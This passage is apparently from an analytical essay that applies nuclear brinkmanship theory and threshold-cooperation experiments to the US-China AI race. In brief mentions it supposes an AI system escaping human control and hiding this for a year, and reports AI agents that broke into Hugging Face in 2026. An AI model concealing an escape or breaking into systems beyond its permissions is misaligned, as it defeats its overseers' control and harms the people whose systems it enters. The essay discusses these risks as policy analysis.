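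Pauly and McDermott think irrational decisions are plausible enough to give the threat force. A leader, or a subordinate with access to weapons, may panic, want revenge or believe a false alarm. Each side knows this about the other, so it cannot be sure how the other will respond to an accident. On this account, leaders can keep the final decision and still frighten each other. The B-59 incident fits this account because the outcome depended on one man's temper and another's calm.

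But emotion makes the effect of a threat harder to predict. In experiments that Pauly and McDermott cite, anger made people more willing to take risks, while fear made them more cautious. An incident that persuades one leader to retreat could therefore lead another to escalate. Leaders of organisations also tend to overestimate their own control and to see an opponent as more united than it is. Kennedy could have mistakenly assumed that Khrushchev ordered the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, and responded accordingly.

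In 1969, President Richard Nixon tried to use his reputation for anger to make North Vietnam think he might do anything to end the war, including use nuclear weapons. He sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace to support the threat. The alert created risks, including two bombers flying unsafely close to each other, but it failed. A North Vietnamese official later said that his government had seen American troops leaving and concluded that Nixon's ability to threaten it was shrinking. The Soviet ambassador took the performance as a sign of weakness.

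Even if Nixon had convinced the North Vietnamese that he was mad, they would have had little reason to expect him to stop once they complied. A leader who uses his temper as a threat needs opponents to fear him but still trust him to reward a concession.

Pauly and McDermott support their argument with general psychology and with anecdotes from as far back as Alexander the Great's siege of Tyre. This evidence makes it plausible that emotion matters in nuclear crises, but does not show how often it decides their outcome. McDermott (2026) argues that psychological biases are common enough to cast doubt on the usual assumption that leaders are rational.

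### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald think resolve decides only some nuclear crises. They sort crises into four types, based on whether either side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Escalation is easier to control when governments have a firm hold on their weapons, understand each other's red lines, can communicate quickly and keep nuclear forces away from the fighting.

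| Type of crisis | Advantage in using nuclear weapons first | Leaders can control escalation | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | No | Yes | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces as fighting escalates | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | No | No | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
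| Firestorm | Yes | No | Nuclear forces | A possible US crisis with North Korea |

The danger was easier to control in the Kargil War. Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and India fought to push them back. Pakistan had signaled that it might use nuclear weapons first if India invaded. India kept its forces on its own side of the line, although this meant heavier casualties. It was close to winning with conventional weapons when Pakistan withdrew.

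Pakistan lost the Kargil conflict, even though Bell and Macdonald infer that it was probably the more resolute side, partly because it had started the fighting. Their inference is weak, since a government may start a crisis because it expects little resistance. Pakistan's nuclear threat helped to deter India from widening the war, but it did not let Pakistan keep the ground it had seized. The threat also had a fairly clear trigger and left less to chance than the alerts during the Cuban missile crisis.

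The classification depends on judgement. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), an exchange with Bell and Macdonald, Green and Long agreed that nuclear crises differ in kind but proposed another way to sort them. The Cuban missile crisis shows why the two pairs might disagree. Bell and Macdonald treat very unequal arsenals as a sign that one side could gain by striking first, but they put Cuba among the crises without that incentive, largely because Kennedy didn't believe a first strike would bring an advantage. Someone who gave more weight to his advisers' views could call it a firestorm crisis. The scheme is also easier to fit to past cases, whose outcomes are known, than to use for prediction.

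### Counting successes

In 2013, two studies in the same issue of *International Organization* seemed to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after accounting for conventional strength and for how states come to be in crises in the first place. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig estimated that states with larger arsenals were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

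Kroenig's explanation builds on Schelling's. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept a higher chance of one and can outlast its opponent. If he is right, the military balance and the competition in risk-taking are compatible explanations for the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats, which are meant to make an opponent change what it is doing, from 1918 to 2001. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, puts the success rates at 20 per cent for nuclear-armed states and 32 per cent for the others. The rate was 16 per cent when a nuclear-armed state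 threatened one without nuclear weapons.

Those figures count against nuclear weapons giving a large, general advantage, but they don't show that the weapons are a handicap. The nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times, which implies about 50 attempts, and six more successes would have closed the gap.

The two studies also measured different things. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, built his dataset because existing ones, including the crisis data Kroenig used, did not separate demands for change from warnings to leave things alone. A state can therefore win in Kroenig's study just by keeping what it has. The two kinds of threat can be hard to separate. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev changed the situation by sending missiles, but Kennedy demanded their removal. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley uses the crisis to question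 how researchers decide which side is the challenger.

Neither study directly tests whether the side willing to run more risk prevails. Kroenig compared arsenal sizes, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not. Sechser and Fuhrmann note in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, that states have rarely backed a compellent demand with an explicit nuclear threat. Most of the cases they studied probably involved no attempt at brinkmanship.

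Each result has been criticised. In an online symposium about the two studies, Kroenig (2013) complained that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's additional tests made military weakness look like an advantage, which he thought so implausible that the data must be wrong. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result disappeared under other reasonable choices of coding and statistical method. The link between superiority and victory therefore looks fragile, while the evidence against a general nuclear advantage in making demands is somewhat stronger.

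### The crises that never happened

Success rates can mislead because states choose which disputes to enter and how much to demand. Suppose strong states demand 80 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 40 per cent, and both succeed half the time. Strong states can then expect to gain twice as much, despite having the same success rate. Weak states may also make only the threats that are unusually likely to work. Both 2013 studies report adjusting for selection, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing information about threats that governments considered but never made.

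Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), argue that both sides of the debate have gone wrong by neglecting this problem. A state that can see a crisis coming and stay out will enter only if it thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning. The states that enter are therefore well matched, so the outcome depends on what they signal during the crisis and can't be predicted from their weapons or commitment alone.

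Downes and Glaser expect nuclear strength to matter more when a threat takes its target by surprise, because the target had no chance to stay out of the confrontation. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellent threats at 30 per cent and found that the successes generally fitted the conditions they had proposed. There are so few cases that this evidence is suggestive at best.

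Powell's models raise a similar problem, since the most one-sided disputes in them never become crises that historians could count.

No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, so the record is also weak evidence of how dangerous these crises were. If there had been twenty of them, each with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all twenty would have been about 36 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would still have been about 12 per cent.

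## Does the comparison require AI risk to rise gradually?

Brinkmanship needs a disaster that is possible but not certain, and the danger from AI might not take that form.

In the simplest alternative to a gradual rise, everyone knows exactly where the danger begins. For example, AI systems might stay controllable up to a capability of 100 on some agreed scale and cause a catastrophe above it. Both rivals would race to 100 and stop, and neither could make a believable threat to go further, as under Schelling's first chess rule. The first to reach 100 might gain a valuable lead, but the rivals would have no shared risk to bargain with.

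Rivals would also need to be able to stop where they intended. A developer at 90 whose next model will add between 5 and 15 units has an even chance of overshooting a line at 100, even if it knows where the line is.

If danger rises with capability, no step is the last safe one, and every advance is a choice about how much danger to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this choice for a single planner with no rival. In the model, AI makes consumption grow faster, and the hazard rate for human extinction rises with consumption. The planner's decision depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it loses value quickly, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth; if it loses value slowly, the planner accepts much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. Two governments that valued growth differently could therefore face the same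 increase in risk and want to stop at different points, which is the kind of difference Schelling's contest needs.

### A line in an unknown place

A sharp line also looks like a slope if nobody knows where it is. Let the line be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer that has reached x without a catastrophe knows that the line is somewhere in the remaining 100 − x units, so the chance that the next unit crosses it is

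1/(100 − x).

The next unit carries a 1 per cent risk at 0, 2 per cent at 50 and 10 per cent at 90. Someone deciding whether to take one more step faces the same choice as if the danger itself were rising.

It also lets resolve affect how far each side will go. A side with a tolerable risk of 5 per cent would refuse any step that starts beyond 80, even if that step were sure to win the dispute, while a side with a tolerable risk of 8 per cent would still take such a step from 87. The comparison with Schelling therefore doesn't require the actual risk from AI to rise gradually, only that the people deciding cannot tell a safe step from a fatal one.

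How quickly the risk appears to rise depends on what developers believe. It rises quickly in this example because everyone is sure that the line exists somewhere below 100. If there is an even chance that no line exists, the risk of the next unit is 0.5 per cent at 0 and only 0.9 per cent at 90, because each step taken without hitting a line makes it more likely that there isn't one. A developer with those beliefs has little reason to become more careful as capability grows.

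With an unknown line, unlike a true slope, any level a developer has reached safely remains safe. A developer that has reached 50 without disaster can stay there for years, or drop back to 40 and return, without any new risk.

A threshold can make restraint easier. In *Threatening Thresholds?*, Diekert (2015) modelled players who share a resource that renews itself fully but collapses if their total use passes a threshold. The players know that their current level of use is safe. If they experiment with using more, they do so only once, and they experiment less when the safe level is more valuable. In the version published in 2017, Diekert found that players don't experiment at all if the safe level is valuable enough, and that this is also the best outcome for the group.

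The players stop after one push because they gain nothing by splitting it up. One push of 20 units is as likely to cross the line as two pushes of 10. Once they have survived the first push, they have more to lose, so if a second push seemed worth making then, it would have seemed at least as worthwhile at the start.

AI rivals who valued what they already had might settle down in the same way, but only if disaster promptly follows when they cross the threshold. If an AI system could escape human control and conceal this for a year, a year at 50 without visible trouble would not show that 50 was safe. AI rivals also want to get ahead of each other, so they have a reason to advance even when both are content with the technology they have.

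### Step risk and state risk

A state risk comes from remaining in a state, and a step risk comes from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since the chance of one by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. The terms seem to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

A step risk from AI arises only when capability advances. Ten advances with a 2 per cent risk each carry a total risk of about 18 per cent, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.18. A developer that stops after the tenth adds no more step risk, however long it waits. A state risk lasts as long as capability stays at a dangerous level. If the hazard rate at that level is 2 per cent a year, a five-year pause there adds about 10 per cent.

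A nuclear crisis is a state risk too, but a concession can end the crisis and most of the danger with it. AI developers that stop still have the systems they have built. If two rivals' AI carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe this year, and the annual risk rises by one percentage point each year they continue to race, the total risk over five years is about 18.5 per cent. If one side's concession led both to pause now, the annual risk would stay at 2 per cent and the five-year total would still be nearly 10 per cent. Slightly more than half the risk would remain, which was just too much for any threat to be worth making in the earlier example based on Schelling's game. If all the danger came from steps instead, the same pause would remove all of it, and one side might be able to press the other into a joint halt.

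*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends the reasoning about state risk. In its first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk if safer levels lie ahead. The paper adds that returning the world to its condition in 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. A later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

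This argument is about technology as a whole over the very long run, and it gives only limited support to racing ahead with AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on their own schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Acceleration then increases the total risk, and can even make catastrophe certain. AI could resemble this example if safety research takes a fixed amount of time whatever developers do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly assumes that a state risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also changes for step risks. If each new experiment carries a fixed danger, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping avoids the danger of the later ones.

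AI probably brings both kinds of risk. Training a much more capable system or giving it new powers is a step. Once the system exists, criminals may misuse it or it may cause harm during ordinary work, and these dangers last as long as people run it. Halting further training would not have removed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because OpenAI had already built them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the launch of superintelligence mainly as a step risk, and treats ageing, disease and other dangers as the state risk of waiting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He grants that superintelligence may arrive through a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but expects the same reasoning to hold. The pause adds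 little risk only if the finished system can be kept safely until it is deployed, and pausing is much harder for a developer whose rival is about to finish its own system.

### Cooperation near an unknown line

Laboratory experiments give some evidence of how people behave when they must act together to avoid a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the students. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged personal amounts, but neither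 was binding.

Half the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. For the other half, the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel selected it after everyone had contributed. Of the 20 groups that knew the number, 18 avoided the catastrophe, and the other two failed because a single student in each broke a pledge. Of the 20 groups that did not know, 16 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The remaining four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and it happened to all of them.

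Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the exact size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. This made no significant difference to cooperation, which broke down because students did not know the threshold that would trigger the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If the line is at 150 and the other nine students contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can pay €6 to contribute his own 15 or save the money and lose €15. If the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs him €1. Each student therefore does better by stopping, even though the chip is worth €2 to the whole group and everyone would be better off if they all kept buying.

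If this explanation is right, cooperation should survive when the range is narrow enough for each chip to matter. With these payoffs, that means a range no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups for each.

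| Where the line could be | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break came between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition also had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. But the results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so Barrett and Dannenberg apparently reused the same groups. The two papers therefore contain less independent evidence than if their 400 and 500 students had all been different people.

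These students also contributed only once, whereas real rivals can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let 240 people in groups of six contribute over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they needed $120. Others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Ninety per cent of the fully informed groups reached $120, compared with 30 per cent of the uncertain groups that received no warning. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 raised the success rate only to 40 per cent, while one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70 per cent.

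With ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent was not statistically significant, but the narrow warning significantly increased contributions. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Tests that gave AI developers a rough idea of where control might fail might therefore do little to slow them down, and even with precise tests, developers might be tempted to stop just short of safety.

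In an AI version of these games, contributing a chip would mean delaying a model or paying for a safety measure. Several differences would make restraint harder. The students gained nothing from getting ahead of one another, while AI rivals are competing for profit and power. A student could make up for another's shortfall by buying more chips, but a reckless AI developer could cross a line by itself, and a careful one could not stop it. The students also knew the odds, and nobody knows them for AI. Studies reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* have mixed results on whether unknown odds make cooperation worse.

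Cooperation would also be easier because there are only a few leading AI developers, and they have more time to negotiate than the students did. The stakes may matter even more. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, if the loss were €150 instead of €15, cooperation would survive even when the line could fall anywhere in a range of about 158 chips, which is wider than any range they tested. Rivals who are convinced that the catastrophe would be vast compared with what they would give up to avoid it could therefore still cooperate without knowing where the line is. The experiments are good evidence that an unknown line can ruin cooperation when the stakes are modest, but weak evidence that it must do so for AI.

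A group could fail without any student using the danger as a threat. Each student saved a little money, and together they crossed the threshold. The uncertainty that makes brinkmanship possible can therefore also lead people into disaster when nobody is practising it.

### Can gradual progress calm the rivalry?

Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that there will probably be no moment when an AI project comes close to a decisive capability, which is when some strategists think rivals will sabotage it. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others. Even a large technical lead would take years to have its full effect, because scientists must check discoveries and factories must make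 new products. Neither the United States nor China would therefore have a strong reason to attack first, since neither would suddenly face total defeat.

Mazarr therefore proposes a four-part strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. First, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would coordinate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Second, the United States would gather better intelligence about AI progress and accidents. Third, it would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Fourth, and most importantly for Mazarr, it would make its society harder to damage by protecting infrastructure, dispersing and defending data centres, and preparing to operate during disruptions. It would also preserve its ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

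He acknowledges that a single profound threshold would change the situation, and that a mistaken belief in one could be just as dangerous. He thinks neither government believes in one now. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a sudden war, but it depends on perceptions that could change quickly if one side announced a breakthrough.

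The argument is less reassuring about a shared catastrophe. Gradual progress may give a rival, in Mazarr's words, "no obvious threshold" at which to attack an AI programme, but it also gives the programme's developer no obvious point at which to stop. If each advance carries a 2 per cent risk, the tenth looks no worse than the first, and a developer can accept all ten without ever deciding that a combined risk of about 18 per cent is worth running. Continued investment, the third part of Mazarr's strategy, would also keep those advances coming.

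*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) extended the Magdeburg experiments with groups that faced no catastrophic line, only a small loss for each chip they didn't contribute. The groups facing this purely gradual harm contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups with an unknown line and 151 for groups with a known one. But they had less reason to contribute, since the best total for them was 100 chips, compared with 200 for groups with an unknown line. Their harm was also mild and certain, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a steadily rising chance of extinction.

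Gradual progress may bring smaller accidents before a catastrophe, an advantage that these games mostly lack. Mazarr expects a long chain of "threat moments", including misuse by criminals and AI systems that cause harm by themselves. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably one. Such incidents could persuade governments that the danger is real and help them agree on limits, but an incident that ends without serious harm may also convince people that they can cope with the next one.

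Where there is no clear natural threshold, governments can agree on one, such as the capability thresholds in the Finnish president's call for control of frontier AI. But going just past an agreed threshold need not cause a catastrophe, so fear of one will not keep countries from crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. If those restrictions cost a country more than it would gain by staying out, it wanted to join as long as others did. A limit on AI would need a penalty that outweighs the benefit of getting ahead.

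## Can AI progress be used as a threat?

A shared danger gives a country leverage only if its rival can reduce the danger by yielding, but that is not the only condition.

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, contrasted taking what you want with making someone give it to you. Making someone give it to you depends on that person's choice. He has to know what the threatener wants, expect to suffer if he refuses, and believe that he will be spared if he complies. The prospect of certain death, Schelling wrote, "gives him no choice". Together with his argument about chance, this suggests five conditions for using a shared risk as a threat:

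- The threatener demands something that the rival is able to do.
- The danger grows while the rival refuses.
- The danger shrinks once the rival complies.
- Both sides can see the danger and what would reduce it.
- The threatener can ease the danger but cannot fully control whether disaster strikes in the meantime.

### A demand for chips

Suppose the Chinese government threatens to have Chinese AI companies drop their safety limits unless Washington relaxes its export controls on advanced chips. Assume that these companies currently test every model before release and don't let AI systems design their own successors without supervision.

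The United States could do what China asks, and China would know it had complied once the chips arrived. But Washington would want assurance that China would demand nothing more. If it expected a second ultimatum, about chipmaking machines, it would gain little by giving in to the first.

It would be harder for China to keep raising the danger. Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat meant to make an opponent act often has to start causing harm before the opponent does so, and the threatener must be able to bear the pressure until it works. He described a film pirate who holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and killing him would not help the pirate find the money. If Chinese companies trained AI without limits while Washington decided what to do, they would endanger Beijing as well.

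Whether China could bear to drop the limits depends on why it had them. If they mainly slow its companies down, China has a reason to drop them whatever the United States does, and little reason to restore them once the chips arrive. Its threat would then describe something it would probably do anyway. If the limits mainly protect China from its own systems, Washington can believe that China wants to restore them, but may doubt that it will drop them for long. The threat is most convincing between these two cases, when dropping the limits is unpleasant for China but bearable for a few months.

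Even then, compliance might not reduce the danger much. Restoring the limits would not remove a dangerous system that a company had already trained without them. The new chips would help Chinese companies build more capable systems sooner, which could add to the danger. American companies would carry on as before.

The United States might also be unable to tell whether China had dropped the limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Developers also work inside commercial data centres, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes as much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States has followed China's AI progress closely for several years. But an intelligence agency that can estimate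 how many chips a company has may still miss that the company has stopped running a safety test. China could announce that it had dropped the limits while secretly keeping them, so Washington might not believe the announcement.

Both governments must also think the danger is real. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with those doubts would see little danger in its rival's haste and would give up little to reduce it.

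The element of chance is the easiest part. Nobody could say when, or whether, an AI system trained without limits would escape human control.

This threat could therefore work, but only if the danger were visible, bearable for China and mostly reversible. A demand that the United States leave the AI race altogether would face a bigger problem.

### Conceding to a rival that keeps going

When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, he removed the reason for the crisis, and the danger of war over the island faded within weeks. Withdrawing from an AI race doesn't end the danger in the same way, because the winner still has its AI programme and every reason to continue it.

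Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar comparison. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives as long as the threat of retaliation deters its rival. In Tan's model of an AI race, a state that holds back suffers the same catastrophe as the leader if the leader's system goes wrong, and holding back does not make that less likely. Tan is describing a deliberate first strike rather than a crisis that slips out of control, but the difference matters in both cases. He may overstate it, because his model also assumes that more time for safety research makes AI safer, and a winner that no longer felt hurried might take that time, which would remove part of the danger.

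The part that stays is the residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains after one side concedes. Call it ρ. In the earlier formula for tolerable risk, conceding was worth L. Now the side that concedes gets L only if no catastrophe follows, so conceding is worth (1 − ρ)L − ρC. Standing firm is still worth (1 − p)W − pC, where p is the total risk of disaster. The two are equal when

p* = [W − (1 − ρ)L + ρC]/(W + C).

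In the standard example, W = 100, L = 20 and C = 900. With no residual risk, conceding is worth 20 and the tolerable risk is 8 per cent. With a residual risk of 5 per cent, conceding is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 900, or −26, so the tolerable risk rises to 126/1,000, or 12.6 per cent.

The highest total risk the side will accept is 1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.05), or 12.6 per cent, which combines the 8 per cent risk it was always willing to run with a 5 per cent risk it can't escape. Conceding wouldn't remove the 5 per cent risk, so that risk gives the side no reason to concede. Suppose the total risk from standing firm is 10 per cent, which makes standing firm worth exactly 0. If conceding would end all the danger, the side would concede and get 20. If conceding would still leave a 5 per cent risk, the side would expect −26 from it and would stand firm instead.

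If conceding leaves a fixed share of the danger in place, the total needed to make this side yield climbs quickly:

| Share of the danger that remains after conceding | Total danger above which the side concedes |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One quarter | 10.4% |
| Half | 14.8% |
| Three quarters | 25.8% |
| Nine tenths | 46.5% |
| All | It never concedes |

As in Schelling's game, the threatener would face these dangers too, so a threat is worth making only if conceding removes enough of them.

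In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety research. The follower therefore does not reduce the danger by stopping while the leader carries on, but if the leader stops, the danger stops growing, at least until the follower catches up.

This gives the follower an odd advantage. Suppose the leader has a basic tolerable risk of 8 per cent and the follower one of 5 per cent. With no residual risk, the leader would outlast the follower. But if a 1 per cent risk remains when the leader concedes and a 6 per cent risk remains when the follower does, the leader's limit rises to 8.9 per cent and the follower's to 10.7 per cent, so the less resolute follower would outlast the leader. The leader can hardly frighten the follower into stopping, because stopping would make the follower only slightly safer.

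However, a leader that stops may also lose its lead. If it fears this enough to lower L from 20 to −20, its limit becomes 12.9 per cent and it can again hold out longer than the follower. A developer that thinks its rival is more reckless than itself may also expect conceding to increase the danger, in which case it will not concede, however high the shared risk.

Conceding can harm a country even if no catastrophe follows. After backing down in the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union still had its arsenal and could resist the next American demand, but a country that let its rival build superintelligence alone might not be able to resist anything later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. It finds that this would be difficult because a promise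 made now has to hold after the balance of power has changed. An aggressive government could act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word, and a penalty for doing so that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

They also doubt that AI will give anyone such a decisive advantage. If rivals share that doubt, or think the advantage will be temporary, a modest commitment might be enough to reassure them. But a government that expects the worst will put a very low value on conceding. If L were −100 in the standard example, the tolerable risk would be 20 per cent with no residual risk and 24 per cent with a residual risk of 5 per cent.

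### Why progress might still be leverage

A leader can still trade its own restraint for concessions. A country that pulls ahead in AI gains power and, as in Powell's 2015 model, may also create more danger. Its rival then has two reasons to want it to slow down. The leader can offer to hold its own systems at their present level if the rival agrees to something less than leaving the race, such as inspections of data centres.

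Suppose the follower's payoff would be 50 if it came second without a catastrophe and −900 if there were a catastrophe. If the leader's restraint would cut the risk from 10 to 4 per cent, that restraint would be worth 57 to the follower, more than coming second safely. The follower might therefore give up a good deal to get it. The leader's progress would then be a danger that the follower could reduce by making concessions, which is what coercion by shared risk requires.

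A firm could also use AI progress as a threat by promising to race only if its rival does. Like Schelling's trip wire, this threat works better for keeping a rival within a shared limit than for forcing it to accept one. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of both firms racing later can give each a reason to hold back now. The danger starts only when a firm breaks the limit, and the threat is believable if the other firm would then want to race anyway.

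Private companies could supply the element of chance. Schelling quotes the speech in which Shakespeare's Henry V urges the besieged town of Harfleur to surrender "whiles yet my soldiers are in my command". Henry warns that he may soon be unable to prevent a massacre, rather than threatening to order one, so the townspeople can't count on his mercy.

An American president could similarly urge China to agree to limits while Washington can still impose them on American companies. The argument would be partly true. Delaney notes that many independent private companies make key decisions about AI in the United States, although he expects the government to take a larger role if China attacks the companies' projects. Investors, customers and competitors push each company to move quickly, and the president may not learn about a dangerous experiment until it is over.

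But Henry's threat also depended on his being able to call his soldiers off. Suppose five American companies each create a separate 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 9.6 per cent. If China conceded and Washington could restrain only one of them, the total would fall to about 7.8 per cent, leaving four fifths of the danger. In the standard example, China would not yield under these conditions until the total danger passed roughly 31 per cent. The threat therefore requires companies that are independent enough to make the danger believable but that the government can still control well enough to reduce it.

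China might also doubt that the companies were independent. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. They were reacting to AlphaGo, the company's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. An official in Beijing who thought this way would give little weight to Washington's claim that it had limited control over the companies, though he might have more faith in its ability to slow them down after a deal.

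Independent companies also make a country harder to coerce. Schelling remarked that threatening a collision to claim the road doesn't work against an unmanned vehicle, because nobody is at the wheel to give way. If Chinese progress alarmed the head of one American company into stopping, the others could take its customers and staff and carry on. Only the government could concede for all of them, and it might need new laws to do so.

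### Why it might only be appetite

The most serious objection is that rivals develop AI for its own benefits. Schelling noted that the same violent act can be coercion or plain force, depending on its purpose. A tank can push its way through an intersection, while the driver of an ordinary car has to rely on others stopping to protect their own cars. AI development is more like the tank, because a country that builds a powerful system gets its economic and military benefits without anybody's permission, and would get them even if no rival felt threatened.

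American leaders mostly describe the rivalry in these terms. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Both are about getting the prize, with no mention of anything China could do to make the United States stop. Public statements are weak evidence of what governments say to each other in private. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States may be taking risks to beat a rival that has not entered the race.

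Fear can keep a race going even if neither side makes a threat. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar case, in which two states would both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each races because it fears being the only one to pause, not to make the other back down.

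These motives make it hard to learn anything from a rival's persistence. By contrast, suppose a government in a nuclear crisis thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its opponent is resolute. A resolute opponent might always hold out for another week, while an irresolute one would do so only 20 per cent of the time. If the opponent holds out, the government should raise its estimate to 83 per cent.

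In an AI race, even an irresolute opponent might continue 95 per cent of the time, because each new model brings in money and the catastrophe seems distant. Seeing the opponent continue would then raise the second government's estimate that it is resolute only to 51 per cent. The government would learn almost nothing about how its opponent would behave if the danger became acute, so it would lack the information that leads one side to back down in Powell's models.

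A developer could signal more clearly that it was using the danger as a threat by taking a risk that brought it no other benefit. For example, it might cancel a safety test that would have delayed a model by only an hour, and make sure its rival knew. A developer that only wanted the technology would not do this. A developer's response to being given a perfect safety method would also show its motive. One that wanted the technology would adopt the method at once, but one using the danger as a threat would lose its leverage by doing so.

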